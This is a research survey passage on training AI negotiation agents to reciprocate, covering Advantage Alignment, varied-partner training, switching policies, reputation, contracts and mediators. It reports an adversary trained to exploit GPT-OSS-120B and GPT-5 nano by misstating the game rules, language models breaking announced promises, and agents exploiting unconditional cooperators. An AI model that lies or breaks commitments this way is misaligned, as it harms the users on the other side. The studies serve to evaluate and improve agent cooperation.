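The change of baseline affects the explanation of why the method works. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) argues that an error in the prediction network pushes the agents toward cooperation early in training. While the agents are improving, the network's predictions lag behind, so results keep exceeding them. The bracket is then positive on average, and the agents train as if their reward included the others' payoffs. If the average weight reaches 1, this part of the update is the same as training on the sum of rewards. This effect fades as the predictions catch up.

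That can't happen in the language models, because the advantages in each round add up to exactly zero across a group of games with a shared seed. The weight on the partner is therefore zero on average from the start, so cooperation has to come from the contrast between games in which the agent did well and games in which it did badly.

### What the method needs to know

The rule contains A², so training requires the other agent's rewards. This makes it hard for a firm to train on its records of real negotiations. As with prosocial reward terms, the agent doesn't need those rewards once it is trained.

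In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) consider it often unrealistic to assume access to others' rewards. In their alternative, like that of Mohamed and colleagues, the agent applies its own value function from the partner's position. They developed it for two-player games without language models.

### Results with Qwen-2.5-7B

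Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, using eight random seeds per game, and averaged the results. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned tit-for-tat. They cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and they lost little beyond the first round against constant defectors.

The next table gives points per round in the two splitting games. For comparison, honest and generous players would average 127.5 points each in Split No-Comm and 50 in Trust-and-Split.

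| Game | First player | Second player | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split No-Comm | Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Split No-Comm | Advantage Alignment | Constant defector | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Split No-Comm | Advantage Alignment | Unconditional cooperator | 134 | 102.7 |
| Split No-Comm | Constant defector | Constant defector | 82.5 | 82.5 |
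| Trust-and-Split | Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Trust-and-Split | Advantage Alignment | Greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Trust-and-Split | Greedy agent | Greedy agent | 27.5 | 27.5 |

Against a constant defector in Split No-Comm, the agents scored only half a point a round less than if they had defected from the start. In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agent averaged 30.0 points a round, which is what it would get if the agents were generous for one round (52.5) and greedy for the next nine (27.5 each), so they seem to stop being generous almost at once. By contrast, greedy agents got 50.6 points a round against agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

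As with tit-for-tat, a selfish partner has a reason to cooperate, because in Split No-Comm it earns 102.7 by always cooperating and 86.5 by always defecting.

Cooperation between the trained agents is less complete. In Split No-Comm they get 86% of the cooperative score, while constant defectors get 65%, so the trained agents close about 60% of the gap between constant defection and full cooperation. Much of the shortfall comes from failed training runs, described below.

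The agents can forgive, with some delay. In one sample game of Split No-Comm, the partner defected once, and the agent defected for the next two rounds, then cooperated again. In a sample game of Trust-and-Split, the partner made a greedy claim, and the agent responded by claiming all ten coins despite holding the losing hand. After the partner left the coins to the winning hand, the agent went back to doing the same. The partner lost ten times as much from the retaliation as the agent gained, which is why it works as a deterrent.

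### Which parts do the work

With β set to zero, the agents end up greedy even when they practice against earlier selves, as noted earlier.

A large β causes a different problem. The added term multiplies two advantages, so it is positive when both are negative. Piche and colleagues found that with too large a β, agents could increase this term by doing badly themselves and then harming their partner. They therefore chose the smallest β that reliably avoided greedy play, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. They scaled rewards differently across games, so these values aren't directly comparable. Still, having to tune β for each game is inconvenient for anyone who wants a general-purpose negotiator.

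Duque and colleagues found that β also affects exploitability in a seven-player game where small networks harvest apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. With β = 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate everything as fast as possible. With β = 1, agents guarded their own bushes and ate with some restraint. With β = 2, most learned to take only some of the apples on each bush and move on, which gave the best results for the group as a whole. But greedy players could easily exploit this strategy, and it did poorly in tests that included them, where the agents that guarded their bushes did best. A developer who picked β by the self-play score would have chosen the exploitable agents.

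Piche and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could replace the training. They instructed models to play tit-for-tat and defined cooperation and defection for each game. In Trust-and-Split, for instance, defecting meant lying about one's hand and claiming all ten coins. The instructions repeated that following the strategy was crucial, but prompting gave weaker results than Advantage Alignment. Prompting is still worth trying first because it requires no training, and stronger models may follow such instructions more reliably.

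### Training an adversary

An opponent that always defects tests only one simple way of exploiting an agent. To look for others, Piche and colleagues froze an agent and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a selfish opponent against it in Trust-and-Split.

The opponent learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025 that Piche and colleagues ran at low reasoning effort. One tactic was to misstate the rules of rock, paper, scissors so that its losing hand appeared to win. In a sample game, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about the arithmetic of the split but didn't consider that the other player might be lying. It accepted the claim even though the game reveals both hands after every round.

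The same trick worked on GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model. A Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct agent did badly at first, began to exploit GPT-5 nano after about 150 training steps, and then widened its lead. The experiment was run only once because the API calls alone cost about $300. Both exploited models are now old, and one was small while the other reasoned little, so we can learn more from the test about how easily a small model can learn such tricks than about today's best models.

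When Piche and colleagues instead froze an Advantage Alignment agent's weights, the selfish opponent learned to cooperate with it. The agent responded to greedy claims by retaliating in later rounds, and cooperating was the only way the opponent found to raise its reward.

This result is stronger evidence than a good score against a constant defector, because nobody specified the attack in advance. But it covers only one kind of attacker, a naive learner, which a reciprocal partner is good at steering toward cooperation. LOLA also withstood an early attempt to exploit it, but M-FOS later succeeded with a different kind of search. The attack on the Advantage Alignment agent took about 12 GPU-hours, a quarter of the time needed to train such an agent, and a determined attacker could use far more compute.

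Any agent that plays tit-for-tat for ten rounds can be exploited in the tenth, because no later round remains in which to punish a defection. In Trust-and-Split, this gains the defector an average of only 2.5 points over the whole game, but it could matter a great deal in a real negotiation where the last deal is the largest.

### Failed runs and missing guarantees

In each of the two splitting games, two of the eight runs ended in constant defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, one run became unstable. Piche and colleagues trace these failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model assigned to its text when it generated a game and those calculated during training. The mismatch led to bad updates, and the model's language drifted until it often broke the required answer format. The model then had to retry its answers, which slowed the games, so these runs also got fewer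 updates in the same time.

The averages in the table include the failed runs. If the failed agents earned the greedy score in self-play, the other six averaged about 119 points in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split, much closer to full cooperation than the table's averages. A developer could identify the greedy agents by their low self-play scores and discard them. That check would miss an agent that had become too generous, so the developer would also need to test agents against a defector.

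Whether the method works also seems to depend on the model. All the runs with OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, diverged, meaning that training broke down instead of settling on a strategy. The cause is unknown, so success with Qwen doesn't guarantee success with another model of similar size.

The language-model experiments had only two players. Replacing A² with the sum of everyone else's advantages extends the formula to more players, and this version has had some success with small networks. In the apple game, the best of ten trained agents averaged 1.63 in tests where five copies shared the orchard with two greedy players. No other method scored above 0.94. In a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues found that Advantage Alignment kept total wealth high with up to ten agents, while agents trained on the sum of all rewards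 did worse once there were more than four. They suspect that having more agents makes it harder to tell whose action caused a shared reward.

However, the extended formula has a weakness: if one player treats the agent badly, the bracket turns negative and lowers the weight on every other player, including those who cooperated. With two players, as Morri and colleagues point out, only the other player could have defected, so the punishment reaches the right target. An agent dealing with four firms would need to track each firm's behavior separately.

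The method also does not limit how much the worst possible opponent could take. A tit-for-tat program in the prisoner's dilemma does, because it can never fall more than one defection behind. A language model that has learned to play like tit-for-tat may respond differently to a message unlike any it has seen. Piche and colleagues found the agents robust to different ways of describing the hands, but they judged this informally from conversations with the trained agents. The stored opponents were also all earlier versions of the same model, so they probably covered only a narrow range of negotiating styles.

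### Taking advantage of unconditional cooperators

When paired with an unconditional cooperator in Split No-Comm, the Advantage Alignment agents scored 134 points a round and their partner scored 102.7. Two cooperators would get 127.5 each, so compared with mutual cooperation, the agents gained 6.5 points a round and their partner lost 24.8.

Part of this result comes from the failed runs. An agent that always defects would score 141.7 against this cooperator, and the cooperator would score 68.3. If the two failed agents played that way, they account for about 60% of the cooperator's loss, and the other six agents averaged about 131 while the cooperator averaged about 114 against them. The rule also doesn't always lead agents to exploit cooperators. Agents trained with it cooperated with unconditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma and in Duque and colleagues' Coin Game.

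The remaining 3 or 4 points benefit the user. The agent trains on its user's payoff, and a partner that never retaliates gives it no reason to take less. One could also argue that unconditional cooperators make defection profitable for everyone else, so agents that take a little from them encourage the cooperators' developers to switch to reciprocity.

Exploiting overly generous models harms the users on the other side. Several of the chat models discussed earlier kept giving when they got nothing in return, and the people who rely on such models mostly didn't choose that behavior. These users also lose more than the exploiting side gains, so the pair's total falls from 255 to about 237. This exploitation is a defect in an agent meant to be good for everyone it deals with, though a mild one compared with that of DUOS, which defected in more than four-fifths of rounds against learners that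 almost always cooperated.

A small fixed weight on the partner's payoff might help. In Split No-Comm, as in Trust-and-Split, any weight above 0.1 makes an agent leave a cooperative partner the items that the partner values ten times as much as the agent does. After a partner treats the agent badly, the negative weight from the alignment term could outweigh the fixed one, so the agent could still punish defectors. The fixed weight would have to stay small, because the larger it is, the more mistreatment the agent tolerates before it retaliates.

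## Learning reciprocity from varied partners and partner models

Advantage Alignment needs the partner's rewards during training, and LOLA needs information about how the partner learns. An agent can also learn reciprocity without either. It can train against partners so varied that it has to work out during each game whom it is playing, or it can use a model that predicts how its partner will respond. The evidence for both methods so far comes from small neural networks in simple games, not from large language models.

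### Training against strangers

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 point and gives the partner 2. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consists of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had, and each was rewarded only for its own points.

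Most random strategies respond too weakly to the agent's moves to make cooperation worthwhile. If a strategy depended only on the agent's last move, its reciprocity r would have to exceed 1/2 in this game, which happens by chance one time in eight. A few strategies do reward cooperation enough, so the agent scores best if it can tell which ones do.

The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both an ordinary policy-gradient method, A2C, and a new one, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). A PPI agent learns to predict the whole course of the game, simulates the next 15 rounds for each possible move, and shifts toward the moves that do better. Both methods used a recurrent network with a memory of just 128 numbers.

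Weis and colleagues ran two control experiments, and both ended in mutual defection. In one, they removed the random strategies, so the agents met only other learners. In the other, they kept the varied pool but told each agent whom it was facing, either by showing it the fixed strategy's probabilities or by marking the partner as a learner.

Surprisingly, the extra information did harm, probably because an agent that is told which partners are learners can keep a separate policy for them. It then doesn't need to adapt to a learner during the game, so the learner can't influence it by treating it well or badly.

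### How mutual extortion produces cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains these results. Much like SHAPER, its "learning-aware" agents remember many episodes with a partner and can see it learn. Agents trained against naive learners learned to extort them, even if they started out always defecting. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative.

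This is consistent with the earlier result that two extortioners end up with 1 point each, because that result assumes their strategies stay fixed. If they can still learn, each has a reason to cooperate more, since cooperation is the best reply to an extortionate strategy.

The extortionate strategy from the first section never cooperates after mutual defection, so two copies playing each other average 1 point each. If one copy starts cooperating after mutual defection 10% of the time, its average rises to 1.18 and its partner's to 1.54. If the partner then makes the same change, both average 1.57. Each change raises the score of the agent that makes it, so ordinary learning can lead both agents out of defection.

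Naive learners are necessary because they make extortion worth learning. Meulemans and colleagues found that groups made up only of learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection, while groups that also included naive learners learned to cooperate. In a mixed group, constant defection is no longer an equilibrium, since an agent can do better by extorting the naive members.

The same account explains why M-FOS agents learned to reciprocate when they trained first with naive learners and then with each other. It also explains LOLA's success. A LOLA agent imagines a naive learner that starts from its partner's current strategy. After only a few imagined learning steps, this learner still resembles the real partner, which is another extortioner, and the two agents learn to cooperate. When Meulemans and colleagues increased the number of imagined steps, both agents kept trying to extort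 each other and scored badly. A new naive learner trained against one of these LOLA agents ended up cooperating on unfair terms.

### One agent in both roles

Weis and colleagues' agents don't need separate naive learners, because each agent learns at two speeds. Within a game, it adapts to the partner using the history of play, with no change to its weights. This is in-context learning, and it makes the agent behave like a naive learner. Between games, slower weight updates teach it to influence partners that adapt in this way. Weis and colleagues tested the steps separately:

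1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. When it then met particular fixed strategies, it found the best response to each within a single game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it. With PPI the extortioner averaged about 0.9 points a round and with A2C about 1.25, in a game where mutual cooperation pays 1.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Cooperation rose within games at first, and the weight updates then reinforced it.

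The third step was less reliable with A2C, where some pairs fell back into mutual defection later in training. The A2C extortioner's play was also irregular, which suggests that it had learned its particular victim's quirks as well as a general way to extort.

These experiments show that each link in the chain can occur. They don't directly show that the same chain explains cooperation in the full mixed pool, but that is a reasonable inference. Early in mixed-pool training, the agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game, and cooperation rose afterwards.

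### Freezing an agent that can be extorted

On this account, vulnerability to extortion helps produce cooperation during training because it gives each agent a way to influence the other. The finished agent could in principle cooperate without remaining exploitable. Tit-for-tat, for example, responds to its partner but can't be extorted.

Training may not remove this vulnerability. Freezing an agent's weights before deployment stops only the slow learning that comes from weight updates. The agent still adapts within each conversation, so an opponent that keeps training can do to it what the new agent did in step 2. The victim could have learned to push back while both sides were training, but it can't once its weights are frozen.

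The random strategies in the pool could even make this worse. A fixed extortioner never offers better terms, so the best response is to accept. Training against many fixed strategies therefore rewards the agent for giving in. Adding partners that extort at first but back down when the agent refuses would probably help.

Weis and colleagues' extortion test used an agent that had trained only on fixed strategies, so it didn't measure how well the finished agents resist extortion. The obvious check is to freeze the finished agent and train a selfish opponent against it, as Piche and colleagues did for Advantage Alignment.

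### Would it carry over to language models?

Weis and colleagues expect their result to carry over to large language models because these models already learn in context and have trained on very diverse tasks and behavior. If this is right, developers would need only ordinary reinforcement learning and a good pool of partners, which they could easily create by giving models different instructions.

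Several chat models in the earlier experiments hardly adapted to their partners, which is a reason for caution. Another is that Piche and colleagues' models learned to defect in self-play despite varied pretraining data and a buffer of earlier versions of themselves as extra partners.

Hiding the partner's identity could also be hard. A language model may recognize a copy of itself by its writing style, and commercial agents will often announce whom they represent. If these clues have the same effect as the labels in the control experiment, the agents could learn to defect against other learners even when the pool of partners is varied.

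### Switching between two policies

Varied training leaves reciprocity to emerge by itself. A designer can instead build it in by training one cooperative policy and one defecting policy and adding a rule for switching between them. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) developed this approach for games where no single move counts as cooperating or defecting.

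They trained the cooperative policy on the sum of both players' rewards and the defecting policy on the agent's own reward. During a game, the agent simulates how much more the partner gains from its actual move than from the move a cooperative partner would have made. It adds these gains to a running debit. When the debit passes a threshold, the agent defects for just long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then returns to cooperating. In the running prisoner's dilemma example, the partner gains 1 point by defecting and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection, so one round of punishment is enough.

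In the Coin Game, two switching agents scored 63 points each, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators and 2 for two defectors. Against a defector, a switching agent scored 16 points less than it would have by defecting, while an unconditional cooperator scored 58 points less. A selfish learner learned to cooperate when it trained against a fixed switching agent, but took every coin it could when its partner always cooperated.

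Judging moves by their value was essential. A stricter agent that treated any departure from the expected move as defection, and never forgave it, scored only 2 points when playing a copy of itself. Judging by value should matter even more for language models, since there are many ways to word a fair offer.

What if the agent can't see the partner's moves? Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, had the agent watch only its own average reward. It cooperates while that average is above a threshold T and otherwise defects:

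$$T=(1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC}+\alpha\,\rho_{CD}$$

Here ρ_CC is the agent's average reward when both cooperate, ρ_CD is its average reward when it cooperates with a defector, and α sets how lenient the agent is. They proved that a partner who pushes the agent's average reward below T does no better in the long run than under mutual defection.

But a partner can exploit this leniency up to the threshold. With the running example's payoffs and α = 0.2, the threshold is 2.4, so a partner who cooperates in slightly more than 80% of rounds keeps the agent's average payoff just above it and averages nearly 3.2 itself. Chance can also help defectors. In a version of Pong where defection caused rare but heavy damage, they exploited the agent in short games because the damage often came too late for it to respond.

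### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Both switching methods still need the partner's rewards to train the cooperative policy. Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, which Morri and colleagues published in October 2026, removes that requirement.

The agent learns a Q-function, Q(s, a, b), which estimates its own total future reward if it plays a and the partner plays b in situation s. A separate network summarizes the partner's past behavior and predicts its response, b̂(a), to each move the agent might make. The agent then swaps the two roles and uses its own Q-function to estimate how well the partner will do:

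$$Q^C=Q(s,a,b)+\alpha_C\,Q(s,\hat b(a),a)$$
$$Q^D=Q(s,a,b)-\alpha_D\,Q(s,\hat b(a),a)$$

It trains a cooperative policy on the first formula and a defecting policy on the second. The defecting policy is more hostile than a selfish one, because it will give up some reward to make the partner worse off.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma from the running example, Q is the agent's payoff. If the prediction is right, the added term is α times the partner's payoff, as in the weighted sum discussed earlier. The cooperative policy therefore has the same weakness as that sum when α is large enough. Against a selfish learner trained with PPO, the cooperative policy alone averaged 0.7 points a round, while the learner averaged 3.7.

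The protection comes from a running statistic:

$$G_t=\max(0,\;G_{t-1}+\delta_t)$$

δ is the value to the agent of the move it would expect from a cooperative partner, minus the value of the partner's actual move. Counting only the current round, a defection when the agent expected cooperation adds 3 points. When G passes a threshold, the agent defects for K rounds, resets G to zero and returns to cooperating. Since G never falls below zero, a partner can't build up credit by cooperating and then use it to defect for many rounds.

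The designer has to choose the threshold and K. If the threshold lets a partner defect n times before the punishment starts, the partner gains n points and then loses 2K, so K must be more than half of n. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent works out the length of the punishment from the partner's gains, which this agent can't see.

Morri and colleagues paired the switching agent with a PPO learner in three games. One was the traveler's dilemma, where each player names a number from 2 to 10 and both receive the lower number, adjusted by a 2-point bonus for whoever named it and a 2-point penalty for the other. In the "frozen" tests, the agent's policies came from earlier self-play and no longer changed. The table gives the two players' combined points per round:

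| Game | Best possible | Two PPO learners | PPO with frozen agent | PPO with agent still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

So a frozen agent can teach an ordinary selfish learner to cooperate. It is probably harder to extort than an agent that adapts freely, because its switching rule fixes when it retaliates. But PPO learners are easy to teach, and these tests didn't include an attacker that searched for the retaliation threshold. Such an attacker could learn to stop just short of it.

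The switching rule helped less in a two-player version of the river-cleaning game, where agents can also freeze each other for five rounds. The main difficulty in this game is dividing up the work, and retaliation is a poor way to solve that. Two PPO learners scored 14 in total, compared with 18 when a PPO learner played with the purely cooperative agent and 16 when it played with the switching agent, though the ranges overlap. The switching agent tried to freeze its partner about 60,000 times during training, compared with 11,000 attempts when two cooperative agents played each other.

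The method also assumes that both players face much the same game. It worked when their payoffs differed in size but had the same order. In Trust-and-Split, it would go wrong in the same way as Mohamed and colleagues' method. One of the training formulas also averages over the partner's actual policy. A rival firm wouldn't reveal its policy, but the agent could probably use its own prediction instead.

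### Judging strangers by reputation

All of these agents need to deal with the same partner repeatedly. Indirect reciprocity works among strangers, because agents judge each other by how they treated others. (The next section covers how off-the-shelf language models respond to reputation.)

Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, studied a game where a donor chooses how much to give, from 0 to 1. A gift of size a costs the donor c × a and brings the recipient b × a. The recipient then rates the donor, and later donors see the rating. A gift can therefore pay off only through a chain of other agents' decisions. Along one such chain, giving more is worthwhile if

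$$b\cdot\frac{\partial a'}{\partial s}\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial \sigma}\cdot\frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial a}>c$$

where σ is the rating, s the donor's resulting reputation and a′ the next donor's gift to it. The product of the three derivatives has the same role as r in direct reciprocity. Lin and colleagues' agent fits models of how the others give and rate, using only public observations, and calculates the combined effect of all such chains. It also learns how to rate others to its own advantage.

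In one test, the learning agent's partners were a constant defector and an agent that gave more when both its own and the recipient's reputations were high. The learning agent reached 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark, while standard methods learned to give almost nothing. When each pair met only once in each role, the result fell to 79%. The learning agent still adjusted its gifts to the recipient's reputation, but it gave everyone the same rating because rating carefully no longer benefited it. If every agent did this, reputations would carry no information. The experiments tested only one learner against a fixed population, so they don't show whether a group of such learners would keep cooperating.

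In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) let agents learn the rating rule as well. Each agent in a group of ten learns from the game's rewards how to rate a partner, using its neighbors' opinions and its own last two interactions with that partner. They placed one such agent among nine that defected by default but cooperated with anyone whose reputation was high enough. It built up a good reputation by cooperating, and the others then began to cooperate with it and with each other. In a mixed group, it cooperated slightly less with unconditional cooperators than with agents that took reputation into account, but it didn't fully exploit the unconditional cooperators because other agents would have found out.

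When all ten agents were learning, they cooperated much more than ordinary PPO agents, but some of their habits were strange. In groups where everyone was connected, agents tended to defect on partners they had just cooperated with and cooperate with those they had just defected on. In another type of network, agents with few connections always cooperated after a partner had defected on them, which looks easy to exploit.

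### What each method assumes

| Method | Partner's rewards needed in training | What the agent watches | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied partners | No | Partner's moves | Training partners are diverse and unlabeled |
| Switching on partner's gains | Yes | What each move gains the partner | Agent can simulate the game |
| Switching on own reward | Yes | Its own average reward | Game is long enough for luck to even out |
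| Reciprocal Q-Augmentation | No | What each move costs the agent | Game looks similar from both sides |
| Reciprocity gradient | No | Gifts and ratings | Others' rules stay stable enough to learn |
| Learned reputation | No | Past dealings and neighbors' ratings | Neighbors share useful ratings |

Varied partners are the easiest of these assumptions to meet for language models, since a developer controls the training pool. Reputation depends much more on the surrounding market. Agents in both reputation experiments kept a fixed identity throughout a game, but a software agent that has defected could easily return under a new name.

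## Contracts and mediators

An agent that can return under a new name escapes both retaliation and a bad reputation. Commitment devices, which make promises (including conditional ones) binding or checkable, can work even then because they don't depend on the agents meeting again. They change the game instead of the agent, so an agent that cares only about its own user's payoff can cooperate safely.

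### A contract on the shared budget

Suppose Nadia's and Viktor's agents sign a contract before they submit tonight's jobs. An agent that defects on a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2 points. If both cooperate or both defect, nobody pays. The payoffs become:

| | Viktor's agent cooperates | Viktor's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Nadia's agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Nadia's agent defects** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

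Defecting on a cooperator now earns 2, less than the 3 for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector also earns 2, more than the 1 for defecting. Cooperation is therefore the better move whatever the other agent does, even in a single round between strangers.

Any payment above 1 point has this effect, because defecting always gains 1 point. But both agents have to sign. If only Nadia's agent is bound to pay, Viktor's agent still earns 4 instead of 3 by defecting on a cooperator, so mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium.

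### Promises that nobody enforces

An unenforced promise doesn't change the payoffs, so defecting is still the better move in a single round. Game theorists call such promises cheap talk, and language models often break them. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned public announcements to nine models in one-shot games, then let each model choose its move privately. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases, mostly without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

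Those announcements may have been easier to ignore because the models hadn't chosen them. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had agents announce their own intentions over ten rounds. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. In the games with the most deception, more than 90% of the deviations already appeared in the agent's private plan. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, which led to payoff gaps that lasted all ten rounds.

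Broken promises aren't always deliberate. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes a long trading simulation in which agents kept only 31.5% of the promises to send money or goods made in ordinary emails, compared with 56.9% of those made in emails classed as misaligned. Bad intent therefore doesn't explain the low figure. Some agents may have forgotten their promises, a problem that a contract that executes automatically would also solve.

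### A mediator that cooperates only if both delegate

A contract with payments needs something that one side can transfer to the other. A mediator does without payments. It is a third party that moves on behalf of any agent that delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. Nadia's agent then has these payoffs:

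| Nadia's agent | Viktor's agent delegates | Viktor's agent cooperates | Viktor's agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperates | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Defects | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns 3 instead of 1 if Viktor's agent delegates too. The mediator makes reciprocity possible within a single round because its move can depend on who has delegated.

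But if Viktor's agent is going to defect, Nadia's agent gets 1 point whether it delegates or defects. So two agents that each expect the other to defect have no reason to delegate. Contracts have the same weakness when it comes time to sign, because signing achieves nothing if the other side refuses to.

### Why cooperation becomes possible but not certain

Tewolde and colleagues prove a general version of these results. If a game has a Nash equilibrium, such as mutual defection, and another outcome that every player prefers, contracts and mediators can each make the better outcome a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response from every point in the game, even points that play never reaches, which rules out empty threats. Repetition can do the same if the game is likely enough to continue, and so can reputation if the players can see a full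 enough record.

In the proof for contracts, every player who cooperates collects M points from each of the other n − 1 players. What a player owes depends only on what the others do, so cooperating always adds M(n − 1) to its score. Cooperation is then the better move whenever

$$M\,(n-1) > \text{the most a player can gain by deviating}$$

With two agents and the running payoffs, this means M > 1. The contract above is the case M = 2. If everyone cooperates, the payments cancel out.

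The proof for mediators uses one that plays the better outcome if everyone delegates and the bad equilibrium otherwise. Both proofs assume that all players propose the same good device and vote for no other. By the theorem, this is an equilibrium, but so is rejecting every device and defecting. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether real agents find a good device and agree on it.

### How language models use the devices

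*CoopEval* tested this with models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Their prompts told them to maximize their own points. They played four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma
- a public goods game with three players
- a traveler's dilemma with numbers from 2 to 5
- a trust game, where an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner who can share the returns or keep them.

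Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times. For contracts and mediators, each model proposed a design, then all the models voted for the designs they approved of. The design with the most approvals won, and a winning contract took effect only if every model signed it.

Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. Under reputation, partners changed every round, but each player could see its new partner's past moves. In a fuller version, players could also see the history of that partner's earlier partners.

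In the next table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after simulated selection, in which models that earn more become more common.

| Device | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
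| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts led overall because of their results in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma they did barely better than mediation, and in the trust game repetition did best. Contracts also benefited from free and perfect enforcement in these games.

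Without a device, only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated often, about half the time in three of the games. This lowered its own payoff, and selection drove it out. With a device, selection raised cooperation because it removed the models that handled the devices badly. In most cases the models' written reasoning justified cooperation by self-interest, so these results don't depend on the models being nice.

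Reputation did surprisingly badly. The models cooperated less when they had the fuller record, which in theory should help because it shows whether a past defection was unprovoked or a punishment for someone else's defection. They even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history yet. The trained agents in the previous section used reputation much better, so off-the-shelf models seem to lack this skill.

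Mediation initially did worse than contracts, partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. In some cases GPT-4o identified delegating as its best move but chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

### Losing money under a contract

Contracts can also give players new ways to exploit each other, since they move points between them. Averaged over the four games, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.56.

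Most of Claude's shortfall came from the public goods game, where it earned 0.85 points on average and Qwen3-30B earned 1.78. Claude would have earned 1 point if everyone had defected and 1.5 if everyone had cooperated. Its result varied widely between runs, so the exact figure is not very informative, but Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The problem mostly went away once selection had made the occasional defectors rarer.

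A binding contract enforces whatever it says, including terms that harm a cooperator. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, as did 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder, and every model except Claude succeeded only 50–67% of the time. An agent that signs too readily can lose more with contracts than without them, because defecting to limit its losses now carries a penalty.

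### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

The contracts in *CoopEval* consist of one number per action. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, gave agents more freedom over their contracts. In their benchmark, CT-Bench, two copies of a model cross a small board of red and blue squares. A player must use a chip of the matching color for each square, but one player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Each gets 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 points for each chip left over.

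Players could promise to pay for each other's later steps. When payment was due, they failed to pay 32% of the time on average, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a judge model turned the agreement into structured data listing who would pay for which squares, and the game made those payments automatically. This raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. In another version, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the negotiation at every turn to decide whether the contract covered the move.

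On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded contract, and only 46% with a natural-language contract. The judge was highly accurate, so misreadings don't seem to explain the poor result. Both kinds of contract usually covered too few squares, providing about 1.3 of the two chips each player needed from the other. Players with coded contracts made up the difference by offering further trades, about 3.0 per game. Players with natural-language contracts offered only 1.4, and when they refused a trade, they nearly always cited the existing contract. The vaguer contract seems to have made them wrongly confident that they had already settled everything.

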